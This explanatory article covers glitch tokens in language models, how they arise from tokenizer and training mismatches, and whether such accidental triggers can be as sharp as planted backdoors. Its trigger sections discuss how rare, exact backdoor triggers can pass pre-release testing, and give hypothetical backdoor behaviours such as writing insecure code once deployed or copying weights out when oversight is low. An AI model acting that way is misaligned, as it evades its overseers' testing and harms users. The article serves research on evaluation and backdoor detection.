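# Glitch tokens as accidental triggers: how sharp can an unplanned trigger in a language model be?

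## What is a glitch token, and what does it mean for a trigger to be sharp?

A glitch token is an entry in the vocabulary of a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that makes the model behave wrongly or strangely when it appears in a prompt. The best-known one is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which starts with a space. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins report that when they asked ChatGPT in early 2023 to repeat that string, it kept answering "distribute" over many attempts. By 14 February, OpenAI appeared to have patched the problem.

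Nobody planted the fault, and it was not limited to one early system. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 among the models in which the problem persists. Glitch tokens can appear in product names, database fields or program code, and if a model misreads one, the error can spread to any software that uses the model's answer. They also bear on the more general question of how narrow the conditions can be under which a model does something nobody intended.

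### From text to numbers

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A fixed program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into chunks called tokens and replaces each token with its number in a list called the vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two older OpenAI models, share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43453. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a run of punctuation or even part of the code for a single character. The space at the start of " SolidGoldMagikarp" is part of the token, and without it the same letters become a different series of numbers.

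Most modern tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a compression method from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to split words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts with single characters and counts every neighbouring pair in a sample of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats the count and merge until it reaches the number of merges the developer chose.

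In a toy text from their paper, "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters "e" and "s" are adjacent nine times, and no pair is adjacent more often, so the procedure merges them into the token "es". Next it merges "es" and "t", which are also adjacent nine times, into "est". It then merges "l" and "o", which are adjacent seven times, and after them "lo" and "w", also adjacent seven times. (The real procedure also puts a marker at the end of each word, which changes nothing here.) The tokenizer splits new text by applying these merges in the same order, so it splits "lowest" into "low" and "est" even though that word does not occur in the toy text.

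Whether a string gets its own token depends only on how often it occurs in the sample used to build the tokenizer, so even a long, meaningless string can get one. This sample doesn't have to resemble the data the model is later trained on. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers typically build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller set of data.

Each token number points to a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, which the model uses in its calculations. One can picture the embedding as a position in a space with many dimensions (768 in the one Rumbelow and Watkins describe), where tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together.

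The model uses the embeddings of all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Each score also depends on that token's output vector, another list of numbers, which in some models is the same as its embedding. The software then picks the token with the highest score, or draws one at random, favoring those with higher scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This is called next-token prediction, and a chatbot produces its whole answer this way. During training, the developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the embeddings, the output vectors and the rest of the model so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher score.

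If a token was rare or absent in that text, training hardly adjusted its embedding, and the token is called under-trained. Land and Bartolo use "glitch token" to mean an under-trained token, whereas Tang and colleagues call a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length. The second usage is better here because it leaves the cause open. Many, but not all, glitch tokens in this sense are under-trained.

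A researcher can also split the same text into different tokens, for example by giving the model "l", "o", "w" and "est" instead of "low" and "est". This is called retokenization, and because it changes the token numbers but not the text, it can show which of the two a behaviour depends on.

### Triggers, planted and unplanned

A trigger is a feature of the input that switches a behaviour on, such as a string of characters, a topic, a language, or a sign that the year is 2028. If someone has tied the behaviour to the trigger by tampering with the training data or the model's weights (its internal numbers), the result is a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance.

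An accidental trigger is one that nobody planted. The idea predates glitch tokens. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) described "natural" backdoors, in models that nobody had attacked, alongside "injected" ones. From here on, "backdoor" means only the planted kind.

The behavior a trigger switches on matters as much as how the trigger works. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, by Qin, Hua and colleagues, gives examples of what a model might do, such as writing insecure code once it detects that it is in real use, or copying its own weights out of the developer's systems when oversight is low. These would be dispositions, which are stable, learned tendencies to act a certain way under certain conditions. Replying "distribute" when asked to repeat something looks more like a breakdown. Both kinds of behavior can have equally precise triggers, but only a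 disposition would give anyone reason to fear a competent, harmful act.

### Three measures of sharpness

People call a trigger sharp, or narrow, and may mean any of three things by it.

One is that testers seldom run into it. The hit rate is the probability that a single test prompt contains the trigger, and it is defined only for a given source of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make the same point about rare behaviours in general, and they warn against reading their own figures as rates in real use. Someone who draws one token at random from the GPT-2 vocabulary has a 1 in 50,257 chance of getting " SolidGoldMagikarp", while someone who goes through the whole vocabulary is certain to find it. Neither probability measures how often the string turns up in what people type.

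"Sharp" can also mean that the trigger tolerates no variation. A near miss is an input that closely resembles the trigger but isn't identical to it, and exactness is how completely the behaviour disappears on near misses. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model given the glitch token "fortawesome" describes a game about building forts. When the same word has a space in the middle, the model describes an icon library, which is the relevant answer. One pair is little evidence of exactness, because a trigger might still work when its capitals change but fail when its spacing changes. The strength of a claim of exactness therefore depends on which near misses were tested.

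Finally, reliability is how often the behaviour appears when the trigger is present. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a related quantity, the "elicitation probability", which is the share of answers to one fixed prompt that show the behaviour. Reliability is the average of this share over all prompts that contain the trigger. Qin and colleagues trained a model to refuse anything related to fruit, and it gave the set refusal on 91% of prompts about fruit and 1% of harmless ones. These figures measure reliability well, but measuring exactness would require prompts on topics close to the trigger, such as vegetables.

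The three can vary independently. For example, a travel company's chatbot might have two faults. It recommends a rival airline in nine answers out of ten when a message contains the booking code KV7Q2, but never when even one character of the code is different. It also recommends the rival in one answer out of ten when a customer asks about flying with a bird of prey, however the customer words it ("falcon", "hawk", "my owl"). The code belongs to a popular package tour and appears in one message out of 200, while birds of prey come up in one message out of two million.

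The code is as exact as a trigger can be, but any tester will find it, because about five in every thousand messages contain it and four or five of those get bad answers. The falconry trigger is broad because almost any wording sets it off, but it appears on average only once in 20 million messages. So a trigger's rarity is not evidence that it is exact, and a broad topic that people rarely mention can hide a behaviour better than an exact string that they often type.

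The inputs that set off a behaviour can be called its basin, by analogy with the land that drains into a single river. The hit rate depends on how much of the tester's sample falls inside the basin. Exactness describes the basin's edge, where the behaviour may fade gradually as the input moves away from the trigger or stop at the first changed character. A backdoor on an exact string is meant to be sharp by every measure: almost nobody types the string, nothing similar works, and the string itself works nearly every time.

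### Why narrow triggers worry testers

Before a release, developers run the new model on a sample of prompts and look at the answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way of doing this at OpenAI that starts from real conversations with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after a user message, let the new model write the next reply, and had an automatic grader look for misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases and set the threshold for noticing a new kind of misbehaviour at roughly 0.003%, or three conversations in 100,000.

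That is a thorough test by the standards of the field. Jones and colleagues say that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while a model in use receives billions a day. But any finite test can miss a rare enough trigger. If a trigger has hit rate *h* and reliability *r*, and nothing else sets the behaviour off, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent test prompts is 1 − (1 − *hr*)ⁿ. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a test on one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The formula puts the chance of catching it at a little under 10%. At a billion conversations a day, the same failure would occur about a hundred times daily.

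If a test finds no instances of a behaviour, we still learn very little about how rare it is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that once a probability falls well below 1/*n*, the count from *n* samples is almost always zero, whether the probability is one in ten billion or ten billion times smaller. Training alone does not prevent such behaviour, because it minimises the average error, and a very rare input contributes almost nothing to that average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point and adds that when a model is used on a large scale, an improbable event can become certain to happen eventually.

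Besides sampling prompts, testers deliberately search for failures, and an exact trigger makes that search harder. If a behaviour fades gradually as prompts move away from the trigger, a partly correct prompt produces a somewhat strange answer, which shows the tester where to look next. Near misses of a perfectly exact trigger produce normal answers, so the tester gets no such clue. A harmful behaviour with a rare, exact and reliable trigger could therefore pass every test and still occur each time someone came upon the right string.

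If sabotage has been ruled out, whether this is still a concern depends on what kind of trigger arises by accident. There is a decent argument that accidental triggers are broad. Models carry what they learn from one set of texts over to others with the same meaning, so a tendency learned from many different examples should respond to what those examples share, which is more likely to be a topic or a situation than a string. For example, a model that had somehow learned to write insecure code when in real use would presumably react to many signs of real use. Qin and colleagues take a similar view. They study triggers with a meaning rather than arbitrary strings such as "abc123", because they consider meaningful triggers a better match for undesirable mechanisms that arise naturally.

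It is not always clear whether a model is responding to an exact string or to its meaning. An instruction to install version 2.12.0 of a software package is an exact string, but it can also indicate that the version has been released, and so roughly what the date is. Testing similar strings can help to tell the two apart. If version 2.13.0 triggers the same behaviour, the model is probably responding to the date.

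Glitch tokens look like a counterexample to the argument from generalisation. Nobody planted them, they mean next to nothing to the model, and a single space can make the difference between a bizarre answer and a sensible one. If they are what they seem, accidents can produce triggers that we would otherwise blame on an attacker. But the match may be less exact than the famous examples suggest, or it may be that only breakdowns, never dispositions, can have triggers this precise. How far do these cases show that a trigger learned by accident can be as sharp as a backdoor on an exact string?

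## What do models do when they meet such a token?

Rumbelow and Watkins came across glitch tokens in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. They were building a tool that searches the space of embeddings for a prompt that makes a language model produce a given answer. To learn how tokens are distributed in that space, they used k-means clustering, which groups points around a chosen number of centres.

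Most of the clusters grouped related words. To see what each one was about, the two researchers looked up the token nearest its centre, and over many runs they kept getting the same few strings, such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings were unrelated to the cluster's topic and usually weren't in the cluster. They turned out to lie near the centre of the whole vocabulary. Web searches turned up little, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about the strings, which is how they found the "distribute" answers. ChatGPT gave different wrong answers for other tokens. Over many attempts, it reliably repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception".

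### Testing the whole vocabulary

ChatGPT was poorly suited to systematic testing because OpenAI kept changing it and users couldn't adjust its settings. Rumbelow and Watkins switched to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and set its temperature to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

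They asked the model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, then compared its answers with the originals, ignoring differences in capitals and quotation marks. The vast majority passed. They then gave the few thousand that failed to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asking it to repeat each list as accurately as possible, and it failed to repeat 374 of them.

They sorted these by hand into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The merely confused tokens are often pieces of familiar words that hardly ever appear alone. When asked for "bsite", ChatGPT returned "website", and when asked for "ysics", it returned "physics". This fault is mild and not very mysterious, since ChatGPT could easily be prompted to write those letters inside a longer word. The truly weird tokens made ChatGPT stall or invent something, or drew an insulting, sinister or bizarre reply from davinci-instruct-beta.

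The figure of 133 is approximate. Rumbelow and Watkins found degrees of strangeness with no clear boundary, and their list had soon grown to 141. The procedure also excluded any token that davinci-instruct-beta mishandled but ChatGPT did not. The figure is good evidence that the fault affects a small part of the vocabulary, but it does not establish the exact size of that part.

### What came back

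To examine individual tokens more closely, Rumbelow and Watkins used twelve wordings of the same request, such as "Please can you repeat back the string ... to me?" Some of davinci-instruct-beta's answers were evasive ("I can't hear you"). In others, the model replaced the token with an unrelated word, for example "dog" for " DevOnline". The replacement could also be another glitch token. When asked for "EStreamFrame", the model returned "SpaceEngineers", a string it would not produce when asked for it directly.

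When asked to repeat a token, the model sometimes spelled out nonsense instead, such as "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" for "oreAndOnline". Other replies were insults, which made the phenomenon famous. "StreamerBot" drew the reply "You're a jerk", and a string of question marks and hyphens drew "You're a fucking idiot". Some replies, such as "You are a banana", fit none of these descriptions.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Text-Davinci-003, another OpenAI model, produced the same insulting sentence when given a string of that kind at temperature 0. But insults are not typical of the answers. Rumbelow and Watkins generated many thousands of answers and published the ones they found striking. A dull pattern was far more frequent. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that roughly 15% of the answers contained " newcom", a fragment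 of "newcomer" that the model can repeat without difficulty.

Li and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks (repeating a token, spelling it and giving its length) and collected 7,895 tokens that failed at least one. Three of the researchers then sorted the faulty answers into five kinds, with a high level of agreement (0.90, where 1 is complete agreement). In the repetition task, 72% of GPT-4's faulty answers consisted of random characters, and another 24% echoed the question or asked for clarification. Unrelated words, the "distribute" kind of error, made up less than 1% for GPT-4 and at most about 16% for any of the seven models.

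These shares probably understate how strange glitch tokens are. Li and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails any of the three tasks, so their collection includes "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled, and a slur that GPT-4 declined to repeat, presumably because OpenAI had trained it to decline. The random characters appear when the token consists only of punctuation or other symbols, and miscopying those is less remarkable than miscopying a name. A stricter list would have a higher proportion of bizarre answers. Still, someone going through the vocabulary in order will see much more garbled punctuation than abuse.

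Some of the answers seemed to have a hidden meaning. When asked to repeat a glitch token, GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, occasionally claimed to be the most powerful being in the world. A reader of *SolidGoldMagikarp II* gave Text-Davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, told it that they were a coded language in which something described its internal state and objectives, and asked for a translation. The model wrote of "a powerful being" that spreads its code across the universe. Another reader sent the same prompt without the tokens, and the model still wrote of "a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential", so the grandiose language evidently came from the wording of the request. Hardly any of the other famous outputs have been tested with a control like this.

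### One prompt, several answers

The answers varied between runs even at temperature 0, when they should have stayed the same. A request to repeat " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. When Rumbelow and Watkins reran the "StreamerBot" prompt, they often got "I don't know what you're talking about" instead of the "jerk" reply.

They guess that rounding is the cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the scores for the next token contain tiny errors, which can differ from one run to the next. These errors normally don't matter because one token is well ahead. But if a glitch token leaves several candidates nearly tied, a tiny error can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

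*A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens* (May 2023) provides some support for this. It describes a group of tokens that ChatGPT took for a different word each time. In ten runs per token on GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, answers varied much more often in this group than among tokens that were merely hard for the model to repeat. With " ForCanBeConverted", all ten answers were different. One would expect this if the candidates had nearly equal scores, but confirming it would require the scores themselves.

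The variation also limits what we can conclude from the 2023 collection. Rumbelow and Watkins rarely ran a prompt more than 15 times, and an answer that a model gives one time in fifty has about a one in four chance of appearing in 15 attempts. The answers also changed as OpenAI updated its models. ChatGPT first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers", then a couple of weeks later as "406", and after that it stopped at the opening quotation mark.

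How reliable a glitch token is as a trigger depends on which behaviour counts. Most of the time the model fails to repeat the string, but very few tokens consistently produce one particular reply. " Dragonbound" produced the single word "Deity" under all twelve wordings, and Rumbelow and Watkins found only one other token that was as consistent, which the model cut short in a predictable way. Someone who plants a backdoor normally wants a specific response, and by that standard most glitch tokens are unreliable triggers.

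### A test with a control

A model might fail to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" just because the string is strange. To check this, Rumbelow and Watkins compared glitch tokens with other strange strings in GPT2-small, GPT2-xl and GPT-J, three models whose embeddings were public. GPT-J is an open model that uses the same vocabulary as the other two, apart from some padding.

These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so asking them to repeat a string was of little use. The prompt instead gave three examples of a string followed by its copy ("Turntable", " expectation" and "215"), then a new string for the model to copy. The new string was one of 85 anomalous tokens, one of 100 random English words or one of 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

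| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated (of 85) | English words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J copied every word and every piece of nonsense but only a fifth of the anomalous tokens, so meaninglessness can't explain the failures. The model receives a nonsense string as a series of short, familiar tokens, which it can copy one by one, but it receives an anomalous token as a single number that it has hardly ever processed. This is the most convincing of the early 2023 experiments because it has a scoring rule and a baseline, and nobody had to judge which answers were weird.

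The test also shows that models can sometimes repeat these tokens. GPT2-xl repeated half of the anomalous tokens, much better than GPT-J, which is a much bigger model, so size alone doesn't prevent the failure. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether the position of the tokens in each model's embedding space was responsible, while a reader pointed out that GPT-J, unlike the other two models, has output vectors separate from its embeddings. Either could matter, and three models are too few to decide between them.

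### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek

After ChatGPT stopped giving its strange answers in mid-February 2023, davinci-instruct models still produced them in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models. OpenAI may not have repaired anything. *SmartyHeaderCode* (Yedidia, 2023) explains that newer versions of ChatGPT use a different tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens, which splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into five ordinary tokens: " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp". Switching to one of these versions would have been enough to remove the fault. The timing is suggestive, since Ava, who writes an AI newsletter, was already trying a new, faster "Turbo" version of ChatGPT on 11 February.

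The new vocabulary brought new glitch tokens. Yedidia looked through 2,000 of its entries and found three that the models had serious trouble repeating: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". GPT-4 mostly behaved as though the token were not there, while GPT-3.5 tended to make something up. One reader could not reproduce the fault with "SmartyHeaderCode", but a reply gave the exact prompt and settings under which GPT-3.5 answered "AndHashCode". *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) used an automatic method to flag many more such tokens in the same vocabulary, with 413 major and 65 minor anomalies.

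" davidjl" is a special case because it was a glitch token in the old vocabulary too. Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 took it for "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". In the experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 turned it into "justice". All of these wrong answers begin with "j", a letter near the end of the real string.

By January 2025, glitch tokens had also been found in another company's models. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* reports on a search of the vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, and of R1, a version of it that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The search excluded most Chinese text and broken characters, which reduced the 128,000 tokens to 70,698, and used two slightly different prompts to ask V3 to repeat each one. Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title, highlighted " Nameeee", which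 V3 sometimes read as emoji and sometimes as mathematics. When asked who "John Nameeee" was, V3 gave answers about John McCain and John the Baptist, among others.

Many of V3's glitch tokens were ordinary fragments ("CHANTABILITY" came back as "MERCHANTABILITY"), and perhaps a hundred came from Cebuano and other languages of the Philippines. R1 failed in a new way. It sometimes treated a glitch token as the special marker that ends its reasoning, broke off and produced confused output, or answered an arithmetic question that nobody had asked. A glitch token can therefore disrupt such a model's reasoning as well as garble a word in its answer.

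The DeepSeek search has the same weakness as the earlier ones. One person filtered the failures by hand after about a day of work, and a strange reply to the token "Espesye" did not recur on later attempts. V3 also occasionally falls into endless repetition without any glitch token, so a looping answer is weak evidence of a glitch. The substitutions are stronger evidence because they follow a pattern. V3 tended to read "asarangang" as a word beginning with "A", such as "angle", and "kasarangang" as a word beginning with "K". "Kasarangang" means "moderate" in Cebuano, and V3 also associated it with temperature.

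Similarly, GPT-3 had turned " InstoreAndOnline" into "Institute" and "Instruction". Training apparently often gives the model some information about how such a token is spelled or what it is about, but too little for the model to copy it. If so, many of these errors are poor guesses based on that information rather than random output.

The DeepSeek results contradict the view of one reviewer of the original 2023 post, who believed that later models had mostly or entirely lost the problem. Tang and colleagues still list models from 2026 as affected, and others can test individual tokens against their definition. A single user's complaint that a chatbot wrote something odd is much weaker evidence, unless the user can name the token in the prompt and show that the answer becomes normal without it.

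BestHub's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the ‘Extreme’ Token* reports that users on several platforms found the word "extreme", or the Chinese character for it, scattered through the output of a later DeepSeek model. This was not a glitch token in the sense used here, because the odd token appeared in the answer without an odd token in the prompt to trigger it.

### Where the strings came from

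Most of the strings are obscure rather than random. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " Smartstocks" are the names of Reddit users who were active in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards by posting successive numbers. " davidjl" probably comes from the user davidjl123, who, as Willison notes, made 163,477 posts there. ChatGPT's answers of "182" for one of these names and "406" for another may be connected to the counting, although the answer "distribute" has no obvious link to it.

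Other glitch tokens come from computer games. " attRot" is a variable in Kerbal Space Program, a game about building rockets, and "PsyNetMessage" appears in logs from the car football game Rocket League. " Dragonbound" comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, which features many gods, so the reply "Deity" makes some sense. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "inventoryQuantity" and "quickShip" come from the code for online shops' product pages. Nobody seems to have traced the source of the string of question marks that drew an insult in reply.

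Each of these strings is rare in ordinary prose but extremely common in some part of the web, where software or a single person has written it many times. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI built the tokenizer from text that included such pages, but trained the models on more carefully selected text that left out many of them.

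## How does a string become a token that the model never learned?

If Rumbelow and Watkins were right about the cause, a model should have more under-trained tokens when its developers borrowed a tokenizer than when they built one from the model's training text. Developers rarely publish all the text used to build the tokenizer or train the model, but some open models share a tokenizer and were trained on different text, which allows a rough comparison.

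### One tokenizer, different training text

Pythia 6.7B and OLMo v1.7 7B are open models of similar size with nearly the same tokenizer, which its developers built from a collection of text called the Pile. Pythia was also trained on the Pile, while OLMo was trained on a different collection. Land and Bartolo tested the 993 most suspicious tokens in each model and counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% even in prompts that called for it. They confirmed 14 under-trained tokens in Pythia and 178 in OLMo.

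GPT-2's tokenizer shows the same pattern. Out of 999 suspect tokens, Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 in GPT2-xl, 103 in Phi-2 (a Microsoft model) and 200 in GPT-J. The last two models reuse GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different data. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, so the most famous glitch token apparently arose in large part because developers reused an old vocabulary with different training text.

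A single document can put a useless string into a vocabulary, because byte-pair encoding counts total occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its oddest tokens. One long token of run-together Latin filler text came from a single document that repeated it to show how long a variable name can be in Java. "BjKPZFq" came from a single document full of encoded data. "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for the German of eastern Switzerland, came from a single file of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect.

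The mismatch can also come from how developers clean the text. GPT-2's tokens for the tab and the carriage return appear to be untrained, although both characters are common in computer files, which suggests that they were removed before training. Yi 9B, a Chinese-English model, has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". A line break is usually written in code as a backslash followed by "n", so Land and Bartolo suspect that the tokenizer's sample contained incorrectly processed line breaks.

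Not every glitch token was missing from training. One token in GPT-2's vocabulary is a run of 64 garbled characters, the kind that appears when software decodes text incorrectly. It occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text, always on pages from archive.org. A model trained on such text would process the token often, but nearly always in contexts that reveal nothing about its use in ordinary prose. This could cause different faults from those caused by a token's absence from training.

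### Fragments that a longer token swallows

A token can also disappear from the training data even when the text stays the same. When byte-pair encoding merges two tokens, it keeps both in the vocabulary. In the toy text from earlier, it created "es" and then merged it with "t" to form "est". Every "es" in that text is part of "newest" or "widest", so the tokenizer always merges it into "est". The token "es" still has a number, but a model trained on the toy text would never receive it.

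GPT-2's vocabulary has many leftovers like this. Its merged tokens are numbered in the order in which they were created, and "reportprint" (30897) comes immediately before "embedreportprint" (30898), which suggests that the shorter string hardly ever occurred outside the longer one. Rumbelow and Watkins list more than a dozen families of nested tokens, including one of five glitch tokens, the longest of which is "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat one of the longer strings, it sometimes stopped where a shorter glitch token began.

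The tokenizer built " SolidGoldMagikarp" (token 43453) from "GoldMagikarp" (token 42202). The gap of 1,251 probably means that the name also occurred without a leading space, as in Reddit's "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", where the longer token doesn't match. Both tokens still look equally untrained in GPT-J.

Such fragments can also come from well-known names and common words. Rakuten 7B, a model with an extended Japanese vocabulary, has an under-trained token made of the last four of the five characters that spell "Waseda University". In Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, Tang and colleagues found that "rastructure" is a glitch token while "Infrastructure" is normal.

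Deleting these leftovers can break the longer tokens built from them. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge that forms "rastructure", the tokenizer split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, which the model then mishandled. Doing the same for every glitch token in the vocabulary repaired about 41% of them in Qwen3.8-27B, but it damaged so many normal tokens that the share of faulty tokens rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

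Only some fragments are glitch tokens. In OpenWebText, " practition" occurs on its own only 13 times, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneer", and it is a known glitch token. In informal tests on GPT-2, "ortunately" also behaved like a glitch token, but " volunte" did not, apparently because " volunte" occurs more often outside its parent word. This is consistent with the idea that fragments become glitch tokens when the model rarely receives them as separate tokens, but we can't determine from a few examples how many occurrences are enough to prevent it.

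### Pieces of characters

Some tokens stand for only part of a character. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, an English letter takes one byte, "é" takes two and most Chinese characters take three. Many tokenizers apply byte-pair encoding to bytes instead of characters. Building a three-byte Chinese character then takes two merges, and the first creates a two-byte token that stays in the vocabulary. Up to 64 characters can begin with the same two bytes. If all the common ones have their own tokens, the two-byte token appears only in rare characters.

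Valid UTF-8 uses only 243 of the 256 possible bytes. If a tokenizer has tokens for the other 13, those tokens can't appear in properly encoded text, so they are certain to be untrained.

These byte tokens make poor triggers because a user can't produce them by typing ordinary text. Users also can't reach the more than 1,400 emoji tokens that Cohere, an AI company, added by hand to its Command R models, because the tokenizer never produces them. Land and Bartolo found that these emoji tokens were also clearly untrained. To work as a trigger, a glitch token has to be rare in training but still possible to produce from a typed prompt, unless someone bypasses the tokenizer and gives the model the token's number directly.

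### What happens to the embedding

This affects a token's embedding because of how training works. At each step, the developer's software runs the model on a batch of text and computes a loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next tokens. It then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that would increase the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way.

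A model uses a token's embedding only where the token occurs in the input. If the token isn't in the batch, changing its embedding would not change the loss, so the gradient is exactly zero. If it isn't in any batch, the loss never moves the embedding from its random starting value.

Most developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights a little at every step so that they don't grow too large. In the common "decoupled" form, the software applies the shrinkage separately from the gradient. If *η* is the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) and *λ* is the strength of the decay, an embedding **e** with no gradient changes at each step as follows:

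**e** → (1 − *ηλ*) **e**

After *T* steps, its length is (1 − *ηλ*)ᵀ times what it was at the start. With a learning rate *η* of 0.0003 and a decay *λ* of 0.1, each step multiplies the length by 0.99997. The length halves about every 23,000 steps, and only about 5% of it remains after 100,000. The learning rate usually falls during training, which slows the shrinkage. If it averaged 0.00015, about 22% of the length would remain after 100,000 steps.

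A few occurrences may not be enough for the model to learn a token, because decay also shrinks what the embedding gains from each one, by the same formula. If a token occurs only in the first tenth of this training run, less than 7% of what its embedding had gained by then remains at the end.

Land and Bartolo's results agree with the derivation. The embeddings of untrained tokens are close to zero in OLMo v1.7, whose developers applied weight decay to the embeddings, but not in the first version of OLMo, which had no such decay. Pythia's weight decay applied only to embeddings in use at each training step, so the embeddings of absent tokens kept their starting length. Land and Bartolo think that this choice probably makes under-trained tokens less harmful, so it may explain part of the gap between Pythia's 14 and OLMo's 178. In OLMo v1.7, the length of an embedding also tracks how often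 the token occurred, over ten orders of magnitude, so there is no sharp line between learned and unlearned tokens.

Only the embedding's length shrinks, while its direction stays as random as it was at the start. Most language models rescale the vector before each layer (each stage of the calculation), which can undo much of the shrinkage. Even when the embedding is very short, the first layer may therefore receive a vector of close to normal length that points in a meaningless direction.

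### What happens to the output vector

The output vector of an absent token has a very different history, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary at every step. Suppose the model has condensed the text so far into a vector **h**, called the hidden state. The score of token *v* is the dot product of **h** with the token's output vector **u**ᵥ, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities *p*ᵥ that add up to 1. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, its gradient with respect to **u**ᵥ is

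(*p*ᵥ − 1) **h** if *v* is the correct next token, and
*p*ᵥ **h** if it is not.

Since training moves against the gradient, each step moves the output vector of the correct token towards **h** and all the others away from it. A token that never occurs is never correct, so its vector only moves away.

In a simplified model whose hidden states have just two numbers, suppose training alternates between (1, 1) and (1, −1). The output vector of an absent token moves away from each in turn. The pushes on its second number cancel out, while those on its first add up, so the vector drifts steadily in the negative direction. In a real model, too, the pushes add up along the part that the hidden states have in common, so the output vector moves away from their average, weighted by the probability the model assigns to the token in each context.

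This makes the output vectors of absent tokens similar. In the simplest kind of training, the difference between the vectors of two absent tokens, *a* and *b*, changes at each step by −*η*(*p*ₐ − *p*_b) **h**. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, both probabilities start close to 1 in 50,257, so the vectors move together and the difference hardly changes. If one token gets a higher score, it is also pushed down more strongly, which tends to close the gap. Weight decay, where it applies, shrinks any difference left from their random starting values.

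Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested this mechanism on tokens that were rare rather than absent. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and split the gradient for the rarest 20% of tokens into three parts. The first part pulls a rare token towards the contexts where it is correct. The other two push it away from contexts where a different token is correct, one when that token is more common and the other when it is also rare. They then switched off each push separately.

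The push from common contexts accounted for most of the harm to the model's predictions. Perplexity on rare tokens (a measure of how poorly the model predicts them) was almost ten times as high with this push as without it. An absent token receives no pull, so only the pushes act on it.

Biś and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), attribute a shared drift in models' embeddings to rare and unused tokens being constantly updated in one direction. According to *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024), infrequent tokens end up clustered together whatever they mean. Land and Bartolo use the shared direction of drift to find under-trained tokens.

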